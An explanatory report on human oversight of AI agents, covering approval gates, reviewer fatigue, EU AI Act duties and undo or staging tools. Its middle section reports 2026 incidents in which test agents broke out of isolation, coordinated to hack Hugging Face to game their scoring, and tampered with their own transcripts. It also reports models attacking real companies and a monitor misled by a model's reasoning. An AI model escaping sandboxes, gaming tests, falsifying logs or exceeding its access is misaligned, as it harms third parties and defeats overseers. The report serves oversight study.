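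The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that Anthropic's testers approved. The testers refused only 6 that it allowed, so having one of them review commands after the classifier would have stopped only those 6 more. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

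The classifier also reduces how much a person has to read. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and 20 are dangerous, then at the rates Anthropic measured on ordinary actions and on real cases of overstepping, the classifier would block about 17 of the dangerous actions and about 40 safe ones. Someone could review those 57 in half an hour, but they would not see the three dangerous actions the classifier let through.

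Auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its engineers conceded that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully, but the testers' results suggest that few people do.

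### Asking less often

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises companies to pause an agent only where a person's judgement would change the outcome, because people asked to review everything start approving automatically. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar practice within the company, where routine work continues and higher-risk actions stop for review. A shop could ask its manager to review only refunds that exceed $100 or the price of the order.

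Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the reason. He assumes a reviewer who catches everything up to some number of requests, C, and then tires. After ℓ requests, the probability that she catches a dangerous one is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If C is 25, she catches every wrong refund up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Over 500 requests this averages about 27%, which is her chance of stopping a single wrong refund somewhere in the queue. If the software instead picked out 25 requests for her, she would do better as long as the wrong refund was among them more than 27% of the time. A program that can compare a refund with an order should easily manage that.

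Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, using risk scores from a language model. With C at 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when every action went to the reviewer, and 42% got through when only 64% of actions did. An attacker can exploit the same effect by surrounding one harmful request with many harmless ones, for example by filing a hundred small, honest-looking complaints before a large false one.

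As Turan says himself, the result follows from his assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and he did not fit the curve to data from real people. Anthropic's testers do tire, but they caught about 17% at their best, whereas his reviewer catches everything at first and never less than 20%. If the manager is like the testers, cutting her queue from 500 requests to 25 saves most of her day, but she may still miss most of the errors. Yan's data suggest the same. In another of her groups, a model handled the easy actions and asked people about only 10 of the 18. These participants approved 46% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 40% among those who had to decide on all 18. A day of 18 actions is too short to cause much fatigue, so the comparison provides little evidence about the five-hundredth request. But it doesn't support the idea that people use the time they save to look harder.

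(Deciding what counts as consequential is also a matter of judgement. Turan had language models play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and they agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. People might agree more or less than that.)

### Showing more, and asking about plans

A preview shows the reviewer the result of an action instead of a description of it. Programmers' tools can do this for files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, and proposes that the file system hold an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping related changes so that the reviewer judges them together.

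Showing people the contents of an action is not always enough, since two thirds of the players in the game approved the harmful script with its contents in view. A preview has to show the reader the relevant comparison. For the misdirected email, it could state that the message is addressed to one customer but contains another customer's order history. That warning would be hard to approve by accident, although software able to write it could simply block the email.

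People seem more willing to think about a plan than about an individual request. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans and 3% of its individual requests. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since developers may just prefer another design. But the figures show that the same people, using the same tool, will push back when asked about something they care about and understand.

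Approval of a plan covers only what the plan contains. "Refund the customer and send a confirmation" is a good plan, but both of the shop's mistakes could still happen under it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan. An agent can depart from its plan, so *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that limits stay in place when the plan changes. The shop's manager could approve a plan to refund $40 to each of 200 buyers of a faulty kettle, and the software could then refuse any refund that differs from the plan.

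### When nobody answers

A request that waits for a person's approval needs a rule for when nobody responds. The cautious rule is to treat the request as refused. When Claude Code runs unattended and the classifier keeps blocking its actions, the program ends because there is no one to ask. AWS recommends setting a time limit for review and having a second reviewer in case the first is unavailable.

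This works well for the $400 refund, because the shop loses nothing by waiting. It works less well for an honest customer whose refund expires on a Friday evening, and the shop should at least tell the customer. For actions that people can undo, Yan suggests the reverse, a short countdown after which the action goes ahead unless someone cancels it. That keeps the work moving, but if the manager isn't paying attention, it amounts to approval. There is little evidence for either rule except that companies use the first, and the choice between them depends mainly on how hard the action would be to reverse.

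Whichever arrangement a company chooses, it can test whether the approver is still reading the agent's requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. The shop could put a false $400 refund into the queue each week, with the payment disabled, and see whether the manager catches it. If she misses it, she may need a break, a shorter queue or a different job for the afternoon. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these tests also monitor employees, and that managers could use the results against them.

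### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, makes some of these conditions legal duties. Under Article 14, developers must design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide, in any situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar means. The Act also requires deployers to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

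Article 14 covers signal and authority fairly well but leaves out time, since it sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that such frameworks specify what overseers must be able to do but hardly consider whether they can do it at each decision.

Article 14 probably does not apply to the shop's refund agent. According to a summary by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the high-risk uses listed in the Act include employment screening, credit scoring, biometrics, education and critical infrastructure. Article 14 would apply to a lender's agent that decides on people's loans.

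Lawyers and engineers disagree about what effective oversight means for a system that acts many times an hour. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion platform, argues that oversight must hold for each action. Suppose an agent has permission to read, export and delete data. Each permission passes a review before launch, but using the three in sequence is theft. Because Article 14 requires oversight while the system is in use, the post concludes that for every consequential action the deployer needs a decision to permit it, refuse it or send it to a person, with the reason recorded. The post also directs readers to Vaara, an open-source tool that works this way.

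Remy Wehrung, replying in the comments, thinks the first legal question should be why somebody gave the agent all three permissions. On his reading, a deployer satisfies Article 14 mainly by justifying the authority it delegated and by keeping critical actions open to later examination. He points out that bank regulation does not involve reviewing every employee's every keystroke, and argues that requiring prior clearance for everything would amount to permanent suspicion and exhaust the supervisors. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, answers that banks do score every transaction as it happens and send a small share to people, and that he is asking for nothing more. He adds that nobody outside the company can check a justification written before launch without a record of what the agent then did.

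The two positions end up close, and the text of the Act allows both. It requires oversight in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, which favours Wehrung. It requires separate confirmation of individual results only where a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In that case, with some exceptions, two people must verify each identification before anyone acts on it. The legislators could have used similar wording to require a person to confirm every output of every high-risk system, but they did not.

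But Article 14 says the power to override must exist "in any particular situation", and for some actions that power is useless unless someone can use it beforehand. An overseer can reverse a loan refusal a week later, but she can't undo an email in which the agent sent the applicant's financial history to a stranger. The more persuasive reading is therefore that Article 14 requires that a person, or a mechanism under that person's control, be able to stop an irreversible action, but doesn't require a person to approve every action. No court has yet had to decide this.

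The EU has also delayed the duty. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The high-risk obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, also gives the December 2027 date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish standards on how developers can comply.

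## What evaluation after the fact achieves and requires

If the manager approves the $400 refund by mistake, or the shop never had a gate, the money goes out and the shop can only respond afterwards. It can repair the harm, hold someone accountable, deter future wrongs, or find out which rule was missing. Each of these protects different people, as the misdirected email shows.

| Use of a review | What happens after the email | Who is better off |
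| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair | The shop warns the other customer and asks the recipient to delete the message | The other customer, in part |
| Accountability | The shop explains the leak to the customer or a regulator, who may demand a remedy | The other customer, if a remedy follows, and anyone who relies on shops answering for their agents |
| Deterrence | The shop, and others that hear of the case, expect the next leak to cost them | Future customers |
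| Learning | The shop adds a check that compares the address in an email with the recipient's own | Future customers of this shop |

Only repair is meant mainly to help the person already harmed, and it works only if the shop discovers the leak, can reach the customer and has something useful to offer.

The uses can also conflict. Employees who expect punishment have a reason to hide mistakes that their company could learn from, so engineers often hold "blameless" reviews, which look for causes without assigning blame. But the customer may reasonably want someone held responsible.

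### Two sets of incidents in 2026

In 2026, two AI companies had to reconstruct what their agents had done to outsiders. Both sets of incidents began in tests of hacking ability, which the companies ran without their products' usual safeguards.

In July OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI then asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700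 of these agents joined the attack.

The agents apparently wanted to cheat on the test. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents had worked out the hidden codes without breaking into anything. But they expected a program to read their transcripts and reject codes obtained that way, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring included no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the codes.

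Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but most carried on. METR found one that refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none alerted anyone.

Anthropic's incidents involved single agents that did not have to break out of their test environments, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left an internet connection open. The models had been told they had none. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the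 company was real. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Complete records that the agent cannot alter

METR could reconstruct the attack because OpenAI had kept transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR started with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI soon added about 200, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To test how complete this first set was, METR took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It found the writers of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

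OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates, found by a simple search for agents that had used the board. With these, METR could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a likely writer. It still estimates that it has a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, because some transcripts break off early or have gaps.

The larger set changed the findings. METR learned only on its third visit that agents had tampered with their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the recorded result of a command differed from what the command had produced. METR found only small trials of this, but successful large-scale tampering would be hard to detect. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two describe different logs.

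The shop can more easily check its bank statement, which will show a $400 payment whatever the agent's log contains, because the agent cannot write to the bank's records.

A transcript is also weaker evidence of a model's reasons than of its actions. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic took this largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had written.

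Researchers returned a model to a chosen point in its transcript, changed the evidence in front of it and let it continue, which nobody can do with a human employee. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, however, went ahead with the attack much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised it.

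In July, Anthropic pointed out that its newest model had stopped by itself in the third incident when it realised that its target was real. In most of these reruns the model carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.

METR could not do this with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had shut the model down and locked it away. That was a sensible way to contain it, but it left the outside investigators without their best means of testing why the agents acted as they did.

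### Someone has to notice

OpenAI had records of the agents' behaviour long before it understood them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around May 26 | A team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | None that OpenAI reports |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, which staff trace to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
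| July 4–5 | Agents overload an internal server, and staff find that they had taken control of it | OpenAI takes the server offline, fixes the flaw and resumes tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are safe |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads staff to ExploitGym again | OpenAI stops the tests and links them to Hugging Face |

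In the case of the June alert, staff found the message board and connected it to the right test, but judged that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding did not see the significance of agents communicating with one another. Nobody had decided beforehand how to respond to such behaviour, much as the shop had never decided whether its agent may pay compensation for a scald.

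Anthropic had no alert, and searched its transcripts only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It began on July 23, had found three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on July 27. The earliest incident dated from April, so repair started about three months late. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed anything.

The first search covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts, including one from January that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic found that transcript in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

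Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed its evaluations afterwards and only in samples, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Samples often miss rare events. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search contained an attack. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. A reviewer would still have had to recognise the attack. Sampling works much better for estimating how often the shop's agent overpays than for finding the one email that exposed a customer.

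### Tracing an action to an agent and a company

At the shop, it is obvious which agent sent the email. At OpenAI, agents chose their own names on the message board, some had identical tasks, and many used one shared login to the internal server. METR therefore could not tell from the login which agent had done what, and had to match messages to transcripts. It concluded that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

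Identifying the responsible company required records from both sides. OpenAI found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and it had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. A victim with less complete records might never have learned who attacked it.

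Even when the company is known, people can disagree about what went wrong and therefore about what to fix. If an open connection caused Anthropic's incidents, closing it is enough. If the model also tends to explain away evidence that its targets are real, it may do so again where a connection is open on purpose. Anthropic moved from the first view towards the second between July and September. It still believes the incidents would not have happened in sealed environments, and it could not identify a single cause of the model's biased reasoning.

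### Who does the reviewing

An evaluator needs enough access to learn what happened and enough independence to report it. METR's three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. They published their findings on August 26, about six weeks after the attack ended. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

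OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and chose the period to examine. That period ended on July 13, so METR did not investigate how agents took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure on July 19. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training and the planned fixes. OpenAI could remove confidential information and limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI made no removals important to METR's conclusions other than those noted in the report. It also says that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting. This is a reason to read the report as an account of what the agents did and not as a verdict on OpenAI.

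The volume of text also limited the evaluation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents made errors a careful person would have avoided and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that a step was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but is not confident it would have noticed a lie.

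METR thinks a full investigation should also trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and test whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. Anthropic later agreed to broader terms for its own incidents. METR gets eight weeks, with a possible extension, and may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are free to share confidential information.

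### From findings to changes

A review is useful only if someone acts on its findings, and even then the response can be too narrow. On July 5 and 6 OpenAI closed the flaw through which agents had taken over its server, withdrew their shared login and reported the flaw to the software's maker, but it did not ask why so many agents were looking for a flaw. It resumed the tests on July 7, and by July 8 other agents had found another way out and set up a new message board.

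After July 20, OpenAI went further by removing the server from the research environment, shutting down the family of models involved and beginning to move risky tests to more strongly isolated machines. It is also defining which agent behaviours staff must escalate and who may stop a test.

Anthropic turned much of what it learned by looking back into controls that apply before an agent's action is carried out. Under its new rules, testing partners should check that the test environment is sealed before each run and that every challenge has a solution, since agents given an impossible task tend to look elsewhere. Prompts should give instructions ("You should not access the internet") and avoid claims that may turn out to be false ("You do not have internet access"). Anthropic also built a classifier that detects attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts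 a person.

Keeping transcripts also lets a company test whether its safeguards would have worked. Anthropic ran two existing safeguards on the first three incidents: auto mode's classifier, which checks each action before it runs, and an offline monitor, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have denied | Would the offline monitor have flagged the incident? |
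| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably not; it flagged about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Yes; it flagged about 50% of actions |
| Internal research model | 7% | Yes, but probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

Mythos 5's reasoning led the offline monitor to treat the environment as simulated, so the monitor missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half the actions. For the internal model, however, the written reasoning revealed the harm. Reviewers would therefore benefit from running the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

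(The new classifier for test environments caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic had built it in response to these incidents, so this was an easy test.)

### Reviewing agents within the hour

Companies can also review agents' work during a long task. OpenAI uses language models to read its agents' reasoning and actions and flag signs of deception, cheating or sabotage. This monitoring initially focused on the coding agents its own staff use and largely left out research tests such as ExploitGym. OpenAI has since extended it to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

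OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

After an hour, it is far too late to stop a refund or an email, but the Hugging Face attack took days. OpenAI says its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got in. The company is judging its own system in hindsight, knowing what to look for, but its claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly on the board.

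OpenAI also reviewed past training in this way. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more frequent during one training run behind the main model, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for succeeding by such means. The review came after the attack, so it could help only later models.

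### Articles 12, 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act turns several of these requirements into duties for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and follow how the systems operate. Other articles require developers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. For a lender, six months may be too short, because it can take years to see whether a borrower repays.

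Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, for as long as the systems are in use. This provision is the most likely to expose discrimination in lending, but developers may need data from many lenders because each has too few applicants for the pattern to show.

Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The developer must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for the most serious disruptions.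 The developer must also investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, which can be months after it began. Anthropic, for instance, learned only in July of attacks that had begun in April. A company that never checked its logs would never become aware, so Article 73 depends on Article 72, which requires companies to look.

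None of the three articles would have covered the incidents of 2026, because hacking tests are not among the Act's high-risk uses and the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, the postponement to December 2027 also applies to these three articles.

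### Reviewing a rented agent

Suppose the shop rents its customer-service agent from a supplier. The agent runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier's software sends refunds straight to the payment company. The request for $400 never passes through anything the shop controls, so the shop has nowhere to put a gate and can only review what the agent has done.

The supplier writes the log and may be at fault for what it contains, so the shop should compare the log with records the supplier cannot edit, such as the shop's own bank statement, orders and customer complaints. Ordinary code can match refunds to orders every night. It can also check whether the agent acted in the required sequence, which Alamdari and colleagues found language models did less reliably. If the refunds and orders don't match, the shop can demand an explanation and reclaim the money while the sum is still small.

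Much of this depends on the contract. Before signing, the shop can ask for complete, searchable logs, a deadline for reporting incidents, a named person who can switch the agent off, and the right to an outside audit. The supplier may refuse, especially if the shop is a small customer. The shop can still limit its losses from refunds by paying them from an account that never holds more than, say, $500. It can't cap the harm from email this way, because a supplier that can read every customer's record can also send any record to the wrong person.

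## When a mistake can be undone

The case for stopping an agent before it acts is strongest where nobody can repair the harm afterwards, as with the misdirected email. But many mistakes are easy to undo. An employee who deletes the wrong paragraph from a file can restore it with a keystroke. If most of an agent's mistakes were like this, a company could let the agent work, review what it had done and reverse whatever was wrong.

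Patil, Zhang and colleagues started this line of work on language-model agents with *GoEx* (2024). They argue that people should often judge the results of an agent's actions instead of its proposals, because results are much easier to judge. For example, it is hard to find the faults in a coding agent's program by reading it, but a person can run the program and look at the output.

Letting the agent act first is risky, so Patil and colleagues rely on undo and on what they call damage confinement. Undo reverses an action, for example by deleting a message the agent posted in a chat. When an action can't be undone, damage confinement limits the harm by restricting what the agent can access. A user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address but not let it use a bank account.

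GoEx is software that carries out an agent's actions and keeps a list that pairs actions with their reversals. If the list has no reversal for an action, a language model suggests one, and the software records whether it worked, so the model should get the reversal of each action wrong at most once. A developer who wants a firmer guarantee can fill in the list beforehand. Some reversals need preparation. For example, to undo the deletion of an email, the software has to copy the email before deleting it.

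### Whether results are easier to judge

Neither of the shop's mistakes supports this reasoning well. The refund request and the bank statement both show $400, and someone has to compare either one with the $40 order to find the mistake. The sent email has the same wording as the draft, so a manager who saw nothing unusual in the draft would see nothing unusual in the sent folder. The customer who received it might spot the mistake at once, but only after the leak. A reviewer learns more from results when the proposal is hard to picture, as with the code for Bee Cheng Hiang's mailing.

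Even with code, people judge results well mainly when something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed them. Participants readily noticed the defects that failed the checks. They often missed the ones that passed, while feeling confident, because they ran general checks that could not reveal the fault or misread the evidence of it. In earlier interviews, one regular user of AI admitted to not going through an agent's work "unless it is not working".

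Patil and colleagues concede that judging results isn't always better than checking the process. They write that tasting a cake makes more sense than checking its recipe, but that with an audit report it may be better to check how the auditor produced it. A refund is more like the audit report, since whether it was right depends on the evidence behind it.

Their running example is an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. They accept that nobody can unsend an email after a short time, so they fall back on damage confinement and suggest letting the assistant read emails but not send them. The shop can't do this, because its agent has to send confirmations. In the email case, their proposal to judge actions afterwards also depends on a restriction set before the agent acts.

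### Restoration and compensation

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have saved that state in full, in a version history or a copy made before the action. Whoever restores it must already have permission to write it back without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

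The $400 refund meets only the requirement about records. The shop knows how much the customer should have received, but it can't take the extra $360 out of the customer's account, and the customer may have spent it.

Compensation is a further action that leads to a state the shop accepts as equivalent, at a limited cost it can know beforehand. If the agent had refunded $4 instead of $40, the shop could compensate by sending another $36. Overpaying is harder to correct than underpaying, because the correction depends on the customer returning the money. An apology for the leaked address is an even weaker remedy, because the shop can't know beforehand whether it will be enough.

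Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes on this basis. The examples below apply their definitions to the shop.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Looking up an order | Let the agent act |
| R1 | Restoring the earlier state exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Let the agent act, then tell someone |
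| R2 | A known further step at a known cost | Refunding $4 instead of $40 | Ask first, or set a budget in advance |
| R3 | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Refunding $400 instead of $40 | Ask each time |
| R4 | Nothing works | Emailing one customer's data to another | Never let the agent decide alone |

The classes do not measure how bad a mistake would be, since an action the shop can compensate for may still do serious harm in the meantime.

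The researchers then labelled 536 tools that real services offer to agents. Of these, 333 change nothing, 31 make changes that a user can restore, 18 make changes that a user can compensate for, 39 make changes that are hard to recover from, and 115, more than half of the tools that change anything, make irreversible changes. A gate that holds only irreversible actions, like the one Mao and colleagues tested, depends on someone having sorted the actions correctly, and these labels are only drafts that the researchers made with AI's help. Sufi, one of the two researchers, was the only reviewer, and for most tools he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Even so, his ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 of the 148 tools he rated, and 67 of his ratings were more severe. He agreed with one of the 31 "restorable" labels and put the other 30 tools in a worse class. The disagreements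 came partly from different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is much more reassuring. Of nearly a million tool uses by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude judged each use in isolation. The two results are compatible because Waghmare and Sufi counted the tools available, while Anthropic counted how often agents used them. Almost half of those uses were in software engineering, and an agent that edits the same file two hundred times and sends one email has a low rate of irreversible actions. The shop's agent is less typical, because almost every complaint it handles ends with an email.

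### What the classes add to a gate

Waghmare and Sufi tested the classes on 2,158 recorded runs from two public test sets, in which an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did tasks such as banking, travel booking and customer service. In 949 runs, someone had planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. The attack succeeded in 47 of them, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action that carried it out. They worked out where different rules would have paused the agent to ask for approval.

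| When the software asks | Attack actions it would have paused (of 29) | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| According to the reversibility classes | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but treating web pages as harmless to read | 18 | 1,891 |

Sorting actions by whether anyone could undo them caught 11 more attacks than asking before every write, with nine more requests. The whole gain came from one extra rule, which treats opening a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read private data, because an agent can hide data in a web address.

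The classes didn't reduce interruptions either. Each rule would have triggered about 1.6 approval requests per ordinary run, probably because so few actions that change something count as exactly restorable. The replay also shows only where the software would have requested approval. A person might still have approved the action, as Anthropic's testers did with many dangerous commands.

### Undoing over someone else's work

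Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, a colleague edited it afterwards, and the recovery software restored the copy from before the agent's edit. This erased the colleague's work along with the agent's mistake every time. A more careful program restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. Another merged the versions, which removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

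In two tests with other software, undoing the agent's action went wrong in less obvious ways. In Git, which programmers use to track changes, the researchers tried to undo the agent's change by reversing the latest one. A colleague had added a change in the meantime, so the command reversed the colleague's change and left the agent's in place. In a database, the agent had created a table and someone had then added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted the new row, but comparing the database with its starting state would not have revealed the loss, because the two matched exactly.

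Whether an action can be undone also depends on where it happens. When an agent closed a browser tab that contained unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three browsers. The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results don't measure how often an undo fails.

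### Dry runs, staging and delayed release

Several techniques let a reviewer see something close to the result of an action while the shop can still stop it, so they count as intervention before execution. A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Cloud services already offer dry runs to predict whether a command will succeed, and Patil and colleagues suggest extending them so that a user can see and approve the state an agent's action would produce. With a staging area, the agent works on a copy, such as a draft of the shop's new price list, which the shop publishes only after someone has looked at it. Delayed sending holds a finished message for a set time, as Gmail does.

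*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines these techniques by treating an agent's whole task as a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. While the agent works, the software makes its file changes in a shadow copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which sources the agent used for each result, so it can trace a message back to a confidential file even if the agent has reworded the contents. At the shop, this record would show that an email to one customer drew on another customer's file. The software then checks everything together, and either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards both.

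Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks in which the danger was spread over several steps. In one, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and prepares to post the summary in a chat. Without protection, agents completed the harmful action in all 45 tasks. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected five only afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The tasks were built around the kind of danger Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is little evidence of how it would handle dangers the researchers didn't think of. On samples of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. When a reviewer approved every held action, the average task took about 31 seconds instead of 26.

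An action that waits may no longer be right by the time it is carried out. For example, the manager might refund the kettle by hand while the agent's $40 refund is still in the outbox. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) describes a design in which agents can only propose actions, and a central service compares the facts behind each proposal with the current facts before releasing it. If the facts have changed, the service rejects the proposal and the agent starts again from the current facts.

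Some actions cannot wait, such as a refund whose reference number the agent needs for the confirmation. Once Cordon has released an email, it can only record the release and help the shop compensate.

### Restoring an agent that has already paid

Restoring files on a computer does not bring back a payment or reverse a change on someone else's system. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of the corrections. If a user restores only the local files, the report disappears but the corrections stay. Planarian therefore saves the local files and running programs, and for each remote change it records an action that would reverse it. To roll back, it restores the files and runs the reversals. This added 1% to 3% to the time agents needed for system and database administration. A remote change can be undone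 only if the remote service allows it, and the reversal can still fail.

A restored agent may also repeat an action. If the shop returns its agent to a point before the $40 refund, the agent has no record of the refund and may pay it again. To prevent this, *ACRFence* (2026) logs irreversible actions. When a restored agent repeats a request, the software returns the recorded result without paying again, and it blocks a request that differs in substance, such as one with a new recipient. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's memory and working environment together but keeps information about the failed attempt, so that the agent can try something else.

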